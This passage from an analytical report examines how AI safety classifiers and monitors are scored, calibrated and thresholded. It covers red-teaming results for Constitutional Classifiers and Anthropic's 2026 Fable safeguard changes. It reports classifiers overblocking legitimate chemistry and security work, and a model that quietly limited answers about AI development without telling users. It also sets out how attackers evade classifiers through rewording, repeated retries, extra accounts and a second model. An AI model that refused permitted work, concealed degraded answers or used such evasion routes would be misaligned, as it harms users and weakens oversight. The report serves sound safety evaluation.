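The AUC hardly changed, so a hospital that compared the models by ranking alone would have no reason to prefer one, even though their forecasts were very different. The model trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points on the patients with unknown outcomes, and gave many of them a fairly good chance of recovery. Relying heavily on the experts' judgements nearly removed this disagreement but lowered the predicted chance of recovery for almost everyone, including patients who did recover.

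Both models that used the experts ranked patients well but lost a lot of accuracy. Among patients with known outcomes, their squared errors were higher than the error of about 0.218 from always forecasting 68%, the recovery rate in that group. Shen and colleagues present the choice between the models as a trade-off and don't name a best one.

The trade-off arises because patients with similar recorded features ended up in both groups. Suppose ten such patients continued treatment and eight recovered, while doctors withdrew treatment from ten others, whom the experts give a 2% chance of recovery. No single forecast can fit both groups. The doctors may have seen signs of severe brain damage that the model's few inputs, such as age and initial heart rhythm, did not capture. In that case, the experts are right and the model needs better data. Or the doctors and the experts may both have been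 too pessimistic. The records don't show which explanation is right. The experts' agreement with the doctors is limited evidence, since both learned from a history in which patients with a poor prognosis rarely continued treatment. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the experts' judgements as beliefs, not as true outcomes.

Better evidence would have to come from patients who continued treatment despite a poor prognosis. Shen and colleagues note that decisions about life support often vary between physicians and hospitals, so a comparison like the one between strict and lenient judges may be possible. Records from hospitals that wait longer before withdrawing treatment would include some recoveries that earlier withdrawal would have prevented. But hospitals also differ in their patients and quality of care, and randomly assigning patients to hospitals by ambulance is much harder than randomly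 assigning court cases to judges.

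## Tests of safety classifiers on labelled data

Researchers can test safety classifiers on labelled text without running a trial, because blocking a request doesn't change whether it was harmful. The AI company still has the text, and reviewers can later label it as harmful or harmless. In this respect, safety classifiers are more like rain forecasts than like most risk scores. A court, for example, never learns how a defendant it jailed would have behaved.

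### From text to a score and a block

Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, often called guard models. A language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word, by giving every candidate a number called a logit and converting the logits into probabilities. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe an open-source platform that uses these numbers directly. Its guard model reads a request or a response and produces the token "safe" or "unsafe". The score depends only on the logits of those two tokens:

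p_unsafe = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)).

The score is 0.5 when the two logits are equal and 0.88 when the logit for "unsafe" is larger by 2. The platform flags the text when the score is at least τ, a cut-off with preset values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Customers can change the cut-off and the list of forbidden categories with every request. For example, a creative-writing site could switch off the filter for political content, while a bank could concentrate on leaks of personal data.

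LLaDA-Guard (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, *Safety Reconstructed*, 2026) hides parts of the text and measures how well a language model can fill them in, first with the label "safe" attached and then with the label "unsafe". The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. While a response is still being written, ProbGuard (Huang, Yao and colleagues, *ProbGuard*, 2026) estimates the chance that the finished response will be unsafe, using the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first few steps.

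All three systems output a number between 0 and 1. The formulas don't ensure that these numbers are calibrated, so researchers have to check them against labels.

### How well calibrated the scores are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested the calibration of nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks covering both users' requests and models' responses. The guard models tended to be overconfident, and the overconfidence was worst under jailbreak attacks, in which the prompt is written to get around a model's safeguards.

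Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guard models on seven public data sets. The table shows five of the 13 models. The measure of ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, over all cut-offs, the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that are flagged. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Guard model | Ranking | Average calibration error | Lowest and highest error on one data set |
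|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.019 to 0.160 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.025 to 0.266 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.021 to 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.032 to 0.269 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.033 to 0.654 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but had a higher calibration error than Llama Guard 3, which ranked them much worse. The differences between data sets are larger than most differences between models. Someone who tested Qwen3Guard only on the data set where it did best would expect an error of 3 percentage points, but could find an error of 27 points on another.

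These errors compare a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, so a score of 0.1 counts as a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence. Overconfidence in "harmful" verdicts can therefore cancel out underconfidence in "safe" ones. For example, if equal numbers of texts score 0.9 and 0.1, and 80% of the first group but none of the second are harmful, the verdicts are right 90% of the time. The measured error is zero, although both scores overstate the risk by ten percentage points.

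Confident mistakes matter more than the average error if a company acts automatically on high scores. Lek and colleagues also report that the share of all texts classified wrongly with more than 90% confidence was substantially higher for Qwen3Guard than for LLaDA-Guard. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give exact figures for one data set of hateful and offensive posts. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, classified 45.5% of the posts with at least 90% confidence, and 67.4% of those classifications were correct. Confident mistakes therefore made up about 15% of all posts. For DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on labelled posts from the same data set, they made up about 9%.

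ProbGuard's test is harder because the classifier has to predict the risk of an unfinished response. Huang and colleagues let a language model write the first ten tokens of a response, then generated 16 continuations from that point. The share that a judge model classified as unsafe served as the true risk. They did this for three language models and three sets of 1,000 prompts. Averaged over the nine combinations, the calibration error was 0.037 for ProbGuard, 0.131 for a version of Qwen3Guard designed for unfinished text, and 0.318 for Llama Guard 3. ProbGuard had the lowest error in eight of the nine combinations, and another classifier, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower error in the other.

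The error for Llama Guard 3 is more than three times as high as in the tests by Lek and colleagues, probably because its developers built it to classify the text it is given, not to predict the rest. ProbGuard also had the advantage of training on risk estimates from the same judge, for different prompts from the same three sources. Both new systems look well calibrated compared with their rivals, but each system's developers ran the comparison themselves.

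Calibration also depends on who decides what is harmful. To check their judge, GPT-5, Huang and colleagues used a set of responses that were half safe and half unsafe according to the data set's labels. GPT-5 classified 41% of the "safe" half and nearly all of the "unsafe" half as unsafe, or about 70% of all the responses. Because the labels classify only 50% as unsafe, no set of scores can be calibrated to both the labels and GPT-5's classifications.

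Wang and Li's results for Qwen3Guard support the same conclusion. The model has a strict mode that flags controversial texts and a loose mode that doesn't. Switching from strict to loose raised its F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, from 68.9 to 82.8 on one data set and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. The annotators of the two data sets seem to have judged controversial texts differently, so some of the variation in calibration error may come from the labels.

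### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Stretching a classifier's scores spoils their calibration but not their ranking, just as halving the rain forecasts does. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives two texts scores of 73% and 95%. Doubling the difference between each text's two logits changes the scores to 88% and 99.7%.

Temperature scaling undoes this kind of distortion by dividing all logits by a number T, chosen to fit a labelled sample. With T = 2, the scores return to 73% and 95%. A score of 50% stays at 50% for any T, so temperature scaling doesn't change any decisions for a company with a cut-off of 50%. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling can make guard models more reliable.

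Other distortions affect some texts more than others, and a single number can't correct them. Lek and colleagues argue that guard models trained to produce one verdict token learn shortcuts, such as reacting to a suspicious phrase. When they revealed prompts to the models a tenth at a time, the scores of several models often jumped from low to almost certain as soon as such a phrase appeared. This shortcut can rank most texts correctly, because harmful requests contain suspicious phrases more often, but it gives equally high scores to harmless requests that contain them. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

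In another experiment, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had the models classify only the response. Qwen3Guard flagged the responses 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompts. The increase was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard and almost zero for two models that use separate instructions for prompts and responses. A company that blocks responses based on a score like Qwen3Guard's would block many correct refusals.

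### When harmful requests are rare

Test sets usually contain many harmful texts, because researchers need enough of them to measure how many a classifier catches. In ordinary use, harmful requests may be rare, and a score that is calibrated on the test set then greatly overstates the risk. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Among texts with a given score,

odds of harm = [P(score | harmful) / P(score | harmless)] × [share harmful / share harmless].

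The first factor describes how the classifier responds to each kind of text. It stays the same if harmful and harmless requests in use resemble those in the test set. The second factor depends only on how common harmful requests are.

When half the requests in a test set are harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 on that set means odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the likelihood ratio for that score is 9. If one request in 1,000 is harmful instead, the prior odds are 1/999. With the same likelihood ratio, a request with that score has odds of 9/999, which is a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

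The cut-off has to move in the opposite direction. Suppose a company considers a missed harmful request nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one. Its cut-off is then a 10% real probability that a request is harmful. The last column shows the corresponding score.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Real probability at a score of 0.9 | Score at which the real probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|
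| 1 in 2 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 0.917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.991 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9991 |

If OpenGuardrails' scores were calibrated on a set of texts of which half were harmful, a text scoring 0.7, the highest preset cut-off, would have only a 0.2% chance of being harmful when one request in 1,000 is harmful. LLaDA-Guard converts log-likelihoods into a probability under the explicit assumption that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the real ratio is often unknown, and use a cut-off of 0.5 throughout.

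The expected calibration error is a poor measure of calibration at the scores that matter here. If a classifier outputs 0.999 when it should output 0.99, the probability is off by less than one percentage point, but the odds are too high by a factor of about ten.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the blocked requests (95 of roughly 5,095) are therefore harmful.

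The classifier can still be useful. Blocking these requests is better than blocking none if a missed harmful request is more than about 53 times (5,000/95) as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one. That may well be true of requests for help with a biological weapon but not of requests for a rude joke. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, though, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% would take a test on about 30,000 harmless texts, even if none of them caused a false alarm.

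### An experiment with changing class shares

Iqbal and colleagues tested how changing the mix of texts affects calibration. They resampled five labelled data sets, including the one with hateful and offensive posts, so that the share of each class changed but the texts within a class did not. The main tests compared Jev with DeBERTa on 50 new mixes, drawn at random around the mix in the training data.

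The change made little difference on most data sets. Financial news was the only data set where Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's. The gap was 1.7 percentage points, but it depended on which mixes were drawn. Averaged over 2,000 mixes, the gap was at most one point on every data set. For the hateful and offensive posts, Jev's error was 28 points before any change, and DeBERTa's was 14. Much stronger shifts raised Jev's error on this data set by a further 2.5 points and DeBERTa's by 0.7.

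The researchers also tried to correct the scores without new labels. The method applies the odds formula with a guess for the new class shares, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the shares stop changing. It also requires the class shares behind the original scores. Jev had no training data for the task, so the researchers used its average prediction on a separate sample instead.

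| Correction for Jev, hateful and offensive posts | Average calibration error after the mix changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.271 |
| Estimated class shares, no labels | 0.254 |
| Recalibration on labelled posts, then estimated class shares | 0.071 |

Using the labels therefore helped far more than correcting for class shares alone. Contextual calibration, another method that needs no labels, divides each probability by the model's output for an empty or meaningless text. Liu and colleagues found that it can help guard models, but it made Jev and the other models without task training less accurate at classifying the hateful and offensive posts. Labels also helped more directly, since DeBERTa needed only 100 to 250 labelled posts to classify this data set more accurately than Jev.

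These results are consistent with the calculations for rare harms, because the changes in class proportions were much smaller. Hate speech made up 31% of the posts in one of the original samples. Raising that to 60% multiplies the odds by about three, whereas going from a half-harmful test set to one harmful request in 1,000 divides them by 999. In addition, the study measured confidence in the most likely of several classes, not the probability of a rare one.

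Correcting for real traffic requires an estimate of how rare harmful requests are. If the rate is one in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 requests contains about ten harmful ones, give or take three. A company might have to label tens of thousands of requests to know which row of the table above applies.

### Choosing a cut-off by risk control

A company that only wants to limit the rate of one kind of error doesn't need to interpret the scores as probabilities. It can instead use risk control, which chooses the cut-off directly from labelled examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to a monitor that checks a conversation or a solution step by step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the cut-off.

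For a score that rises with harmfulness, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect n safe conversations from the population in which the monitor will operate.
2. For each candidate cut-off, find the fraction R̂ of them that would trigger an alarm at any step.
3. Choose the lowest cut-off for which (n × R̂ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε, where ε is the permitted false-alarm rate.

With 99 safe conversations and ε = 5%, the cut-off may cause at most four false alarms among them. Each conversation has a highest score, and the cut-off is the fifth highest of these 99 values. If a new safe conversation comes from the same population, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

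This guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, or even useful ones. With random scores, the monitor would still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of unsafe conversations. The false-alarm rate also doesn't depend on how common unsafe conversations are, because it is calculated only from safe ones, but the share of alarms that are justified does. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and one unsafe conversation in 10,000, only about 0.2% of alarms would be justified even if the monitor caught every unsafe conversation.

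A very low target requires many examples. Because of the extra 1 in step 3, n must be at least 1/ε − 1, which is 199 for a rate of 0.5% and 9,999 for 0.01%.

The 5% is an average over the samples one might have collected, so an unlucky sample can lead to a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version, which replaces R̂ with an upper confidence bound on the real false-alarm rate. The rate then stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. This version sets a more cautious cut-off, so it catches fewer unsafe cases.

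The same method can limit missed detections instead, by using unsafe examples to find the highest cut-off that keeps the miss rate below the target. A single cut-off generally can't meet strict targets for both missed detections and false alarms unless the score separates safe and unsafe cases well.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the procedure on mathematical solutions, where "unsafe" meant incorrect, and on two collections of harmful text. The false-alarm rate stayed within the target in every test. The share of unsafe cases caught depended on the score.

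| Material | Source of the score | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses (FineHarm) | Detector trained on the same data set | Close to 100% |
| Conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful answers | Llama Guard | Below 80% |
| Solutions by a weak model, with about 30% false alarms | Separate model that checks each step | Above 90% |
| The same solutions, with about 30% false alarms | The weak model's own token probabilities | About 50% |

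They compared the simple cut-off with e-valuators, which accumulate statistical evidence over the steps. An e-valuator caught more of the unsafe conversations in the second row, but the cut-off raised its alarms earlier. On the mathematical solutions, the cut-off raised its alarms after about half of the steps. One version of the e-valuator exceeded its target false-alarm rate on the weak model's solutions when the target was 5% or 10%.

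Schirmer and colleagues tested the guarantee against missed detections only on mathematics. It held, but keeping misses low caused many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the method than about harmful requests. The false-alarm targets in their comparison of scores ranged from 5% to 50%, far above what would be acceptable in a widely used chatbot.

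### Text that doesn't react

In all these tests, the text stays the same whatever the cut-off, which in performative prediction is called a constant distribution map. People wrote the benchmark requests, including the jailbreak prompts, before the researchers chose a cut-off. Iqbal and colleagues changed how often each kind of text appeared but kept the same texts. Risk control requires the labelled examples and the later cases to come from the same population.

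This is reasonable for a user who asks an innocent question and doesn't know that a classifier exists, but not for someone who sees a request blocked and rewords it. *Performative Risk Control* adds a margin for such reactions, but using it requires knowing how large they can be. Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers by paying people to get past them.

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 versions then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. The guaranteed 5% miss rate still holds for individual requests, but it doesn't hold for the people who send them. Attackers who learn from each block would succeed more often, and the miss rate per request would also rise.

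## Safety classifiers in red-teaming and in use

AI companies use red-teaming to test how well a safety classifier handles people who reword blocked requests. They ask people to attack the system and often pay them when they succeed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results from two generations of one defence, and in 2026 it repeatedly changed what its deployed classifiers block.

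### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A non-expert would need many correct answers to make such a weapon, so a defence can miss some requests and still be useful.

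The design starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each topic, and the researchers train two classifiers on varied versions of these texts. One classifier scores the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If that probability passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer.

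For a later version of the system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set while staying within limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false-alarm rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They did not derive their cut-offs from how bad each kind of error would be.

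For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Of the 113 reports, nine had answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give, but none had such answers to all ten. No report had answers to more than five questions with a level of detail similar to that model's.

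The prototype's cut-offs were so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The test shows that classifiers can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but at a setting no company could use. Participants also earned money for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for better attacks.

The second version covered only chemical weapons and was much less strict. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it increased the computation required by 23.7%. It let through fewer than 5% of the jailbreak attempts in a fixed collection, compared with 86% without classifiers. Nobody had the chance to adapt their attacks to this version, so this evaluation was closer to a labelled test than to red-teaming.

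Refusal rates also differ widely between users, which the average doesn't show. The false-alarm rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A chemist could therefore find the system almost unusable while most people never noticed the problem.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round of attacks on the earlier design, this time with cut-offs loose enough for everyday use. The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got at least half the detail on more than five of eight questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

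In the new design, a single classifier now reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. The design also splits checking into two stages to save computing power. The first stage in the final version is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the guarded model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some computing time, so the probe's cut-off can be low.

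The table compares four systems. The computing cost of the earlier design is set to 100.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

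The saving in computing costs is large. The evidence that the final version is harder to attack is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. No participant found an attack on the final version that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants also found no attack on the two-stage system that obtained full detail on all the questions, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

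Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two figures come from different samples and different lists of forbidden topics. In their own comparison, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%. They measured the final rate in December 2025 through a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores, so nobody was reacting to its decisions.

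A successful attack can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Under two attacks of the kinds that had worked against the earlier design, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. A harmful request that the classifier misses may therefore do less harm than the same request to an unguarded model, although attackers could look for methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

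### Errors per request and errors per person

All these rates are per request, but one person can send many requests. If each request has an independent chance e of an error, the chance of at least one error in n requests is 1 − (1 − e)^n.

| Error rate per request | 20 requests | 200 requests | 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

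The formula applies to both missed attacks and false alarms. The 64% in the bottom row comes from the previous section's example of an attacker who tries 20 times. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a legitimate user has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once in 200 requests.

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each block, and their successes cluster because an attack that has worked once will probably work again. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ took 30 hours to find, but anyone who knows it can reuse it immediately. Clustering can also make the formula overestimate an attacker's chance of success. If 5% of attackers know a method that always works and the others never succeed, the miss rate is still 5% per request, but only 5% of attackers get through in 20 attempts.

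False alarms also cluster. A rate of 0.5% could mean that 1% of users have half of their requests blocked and can hardly work, while everyone else has none blocked. The chemistry results suggest this kind of clustering. At the GPQA rate, someone who asks ten questions has a 95% chance of at least one block, compared with 14% at the MMLU rate.

An attacker who needs several answers is less likely to succeed than one who needs only one. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. Retrying raises the attacker's chances. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts at each of ten steps gets all ten answers 1.2% of the time, but one who makes 100 attempts at each step does so 94% of the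 time. These figures assume that the attacker can recognise a correct answer, which non-experts often can't.

### Scoring conversations and accounts

A company can make retrying harder by suspending an account after, say, its third blocked attempt. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt then has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting through before the suspension, compared with 64% over 20 attempts. With five accounts, the chance rises to 54%.

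A legitimate user with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of at least three blocks in 20 requests. In 200 requests the chance is 8%, so the company should count only recent blocks. But if false alarms cluster, the rule will suspend legitimate users. Someone who asks 20 advanced chemistry questions, with false alarms at the GPQA rate, has a 92% chance of at least three blocks.

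Scoring a whole conversation lets weak evidence add up. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of message is five times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. One such message raises the probability of harm to 0.05%, and three raise it to 1.2% if they are independent evidence. Messages about the same subject usually aren't independent, so the real probability is lower. Carrying evidence forward can also prolong a mistake. Anthropic's classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a user may therefore trigger the same block again while the original request is still part of the conversation.

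Some misuse can be detected only by examining several requests together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, describes about 74 hours of attacks by the firm Trajectory Labs. The testers sent over 6,500 requests and never obtained a working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one by also using a second, weaker model. Anthropic judged that its policy permitted the individual requests to Fable 5.1, so a classifier that enforced the policy perfectly on each request would still have allowed them.

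According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company already uses "account trust signals" to reduce false alarms, and organisations that do legitimate security or biology work can apply for fewer restrictions. It also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. This raises the cost of each attempt, which in models of strategic classification makes people change their behaviour less. The charge applies only to topics with the lowest false-alarm rates, so that fewer innocent users pay for the classifier's mistakes.

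### What a block leaves unknown

When a classifier blocks a request, the company keeps the text of the request, but nobody sees the answer the model would have given or what the person would have done with it. The answer might have been useless or harmless. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the record contains only the part generated before the stop.

Retraining on the system's own decisions can therefore make its errors look correct. In the previous section's example of a million requests, a classifier blocked 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose the company labels every blocked request as harmful and every answered request as harmless. A new classifier that repeats all the old decisions then appears to make no mistakes, although it still misses five harmful requests and 98% of its blocks are false alarms.

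Outside reports only partly correct this. People whose harmless requests are blocked have a reason to complain, and Anthropic says such reports help it narrow its safeguards. People who obtain a harmful answer usually don't report it unless a company pays them to. A company that relied on complaints alone would hear mostly about false alarms, and some complaints could come from attackers.

Human review of blocked requests measures false alarms well. In the example, a random sample of 500 blocked requests would contain about nine harmful ones, which is enough to show that most blocks are mistakes. Misses are much harder to find, because the five missed requests are among roughly 995,000 answered ones. A random sample of 10,000 answered requests would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

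Reviewers can improve their chances of finding missed harmful requests by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off. If they read one in ten of the requests there and one in 10,000 of those with lower scores, they can count each harmful request in the first group as ten and each one in the second as 10,000. The estimated total is right on average, but it is precise only if most misses score near the cut-off, and a good jailbreak may score very low.

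Flagging requests without blocking them gives more complete records. If a company answers a random 2% of the requests that score just above the cut-off, it sees the full answers and what the users ask next, and each case represents 50 such requests. But some harmful answers reach people, so the method suits only low-risk topics, and its results may not apply to dangerous ones. For dangerous topics, the company could have the model write answers that only reviewers see. This would show whether the answers were harmful, but not what the users would have done with them.

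For Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead took cybersecurity traffic from two older models with less strict safeguards, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of these each newer system would have blocked. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than its predecessor, Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. The traffic includes the older models' answers to requests that the newer systems would have blocked. However, users wrote those requests under the older safeguards, and the language model may have mislabeled some sessions.

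### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, most flagged requests were passed to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls fallback, rather than simply refused. In September 2026, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable models went to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

Fallback changes the best cut-off because it makes false alarms cheaper. Let c be the cost of flagging a harmless request, M the harm from the strong model's answer to a harmful one, and r the harm from the weaker model's answer. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, fallback is better than a normal answer when

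p > c / (c + M − r).

Suppose that refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of harm, answering a harmful one does 99 (M = 99), and refusing a harmful one prevents all of that harm. The cut-off for refusal is then 1%. If the weaker model satisfies most harmless users (c = 0.2) and gives attackers little help (r = 9), the cut-off for fallback is about 0.2%, so the company should flag many more requests than it would if it refused them. If the weaker model is almost as dangerous as the strong one (r = 98) and c is still 0.2, the cut-off rises to 17%, because switching models prevents little harm.

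Anthropic's evidence on r is indirect. Its classifiers fired throughout all the cybersecurity capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. This is evidence that Fable 5.1 gives no more help than Opus 4.8 when the classifiers fire, but attackers try to keep them from firing.

Users normally see a notice when their request is switched to another model. For requests about developing advanced language models, however, the system at first limited Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user. After what the software developer Simon Willison described on his blog as a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) also reported the change. Hiding the intervention makes it harder for attackers to learn where the cut-off is, but it also prevents legitimate users from noticing and reporting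 false alarms, so the company loses one of its few sources of correct labels.

### How the boundaries moved in 2026

Before Fable 5's release, a testing partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and obtained no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", so the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions.

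Complaints followed immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post (SC Media). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. A practitioner in SecurityBrief described this as a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and reported seeing significantly more blocks of legitimate security prompts. Anthropic's figure and the practitioner's experience can both be true, because security teams send many more prompts about security than the average user does and so see more false positives. The 5% also includes blocks that Anthropic intended, and it counts sessions rather than requests. If every session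 had 20 requests and flags were independent, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that only about 0.25% of requests triggered a fallback.

The first major change made the safeguards stricter. Amazon researchers reported a way to get past them, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities and that the bypass reached only the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Access resumed on 1 July. The 99% figure applies to a known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new techniques that people develop in response to it.

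In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Moving the old classifier's cut-off would have reduced false alarms only by letting more harmful requests through. Retraining can reduce both errors, but the 85% figure measures only the drop in how often the system flags requests. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests.

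Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It expected significantly fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, though still more than with Opus 5.

Claims about false-alarm rates are hard to compare over time because they depend on what counts as a false alarm. In describing its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It deliberately blocks a large fraction of the low-risk dual-use requests as part of its safety margin. A security researcher might count all of these blocks as errors. If Anthropic later reclassifies some requests, its false-alarm rate can change even if the classifier blocks the same requests as before.

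### What people do after a block

Anthropic's announcements of these changes give the number of blocks and fallbacks but contain little about what users did next. Its help pages list the options: edit the message and retry, continue with the weaker model, apply for fewer restrictions, or report a mistake. An innocent user who edits and retries leaves the same kind of record as an attacker who is testing the classifier, so counting retries doesn't distinguish the two.

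Red-teaming doesn't show how people respond to being blocked in real use, because its participants are paid to keep trying. Most ordinary users may give up after one block, while a determined attacker may persist for longer than any participant in a bounty programme. The Facebook study suggests that deleting a comment deters some people from breaking the rules again, but it couldn't rule out that they had learned to avoid detection.

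A company could apply the same method to its own logs and have reviewers read a sample of what users on each side of the cut-off went on to ask. If users just above the cut-off later sent as many harmful requests as those just below it, but their requests scored lower, they would have learned from being blocked how to evade the classifier.
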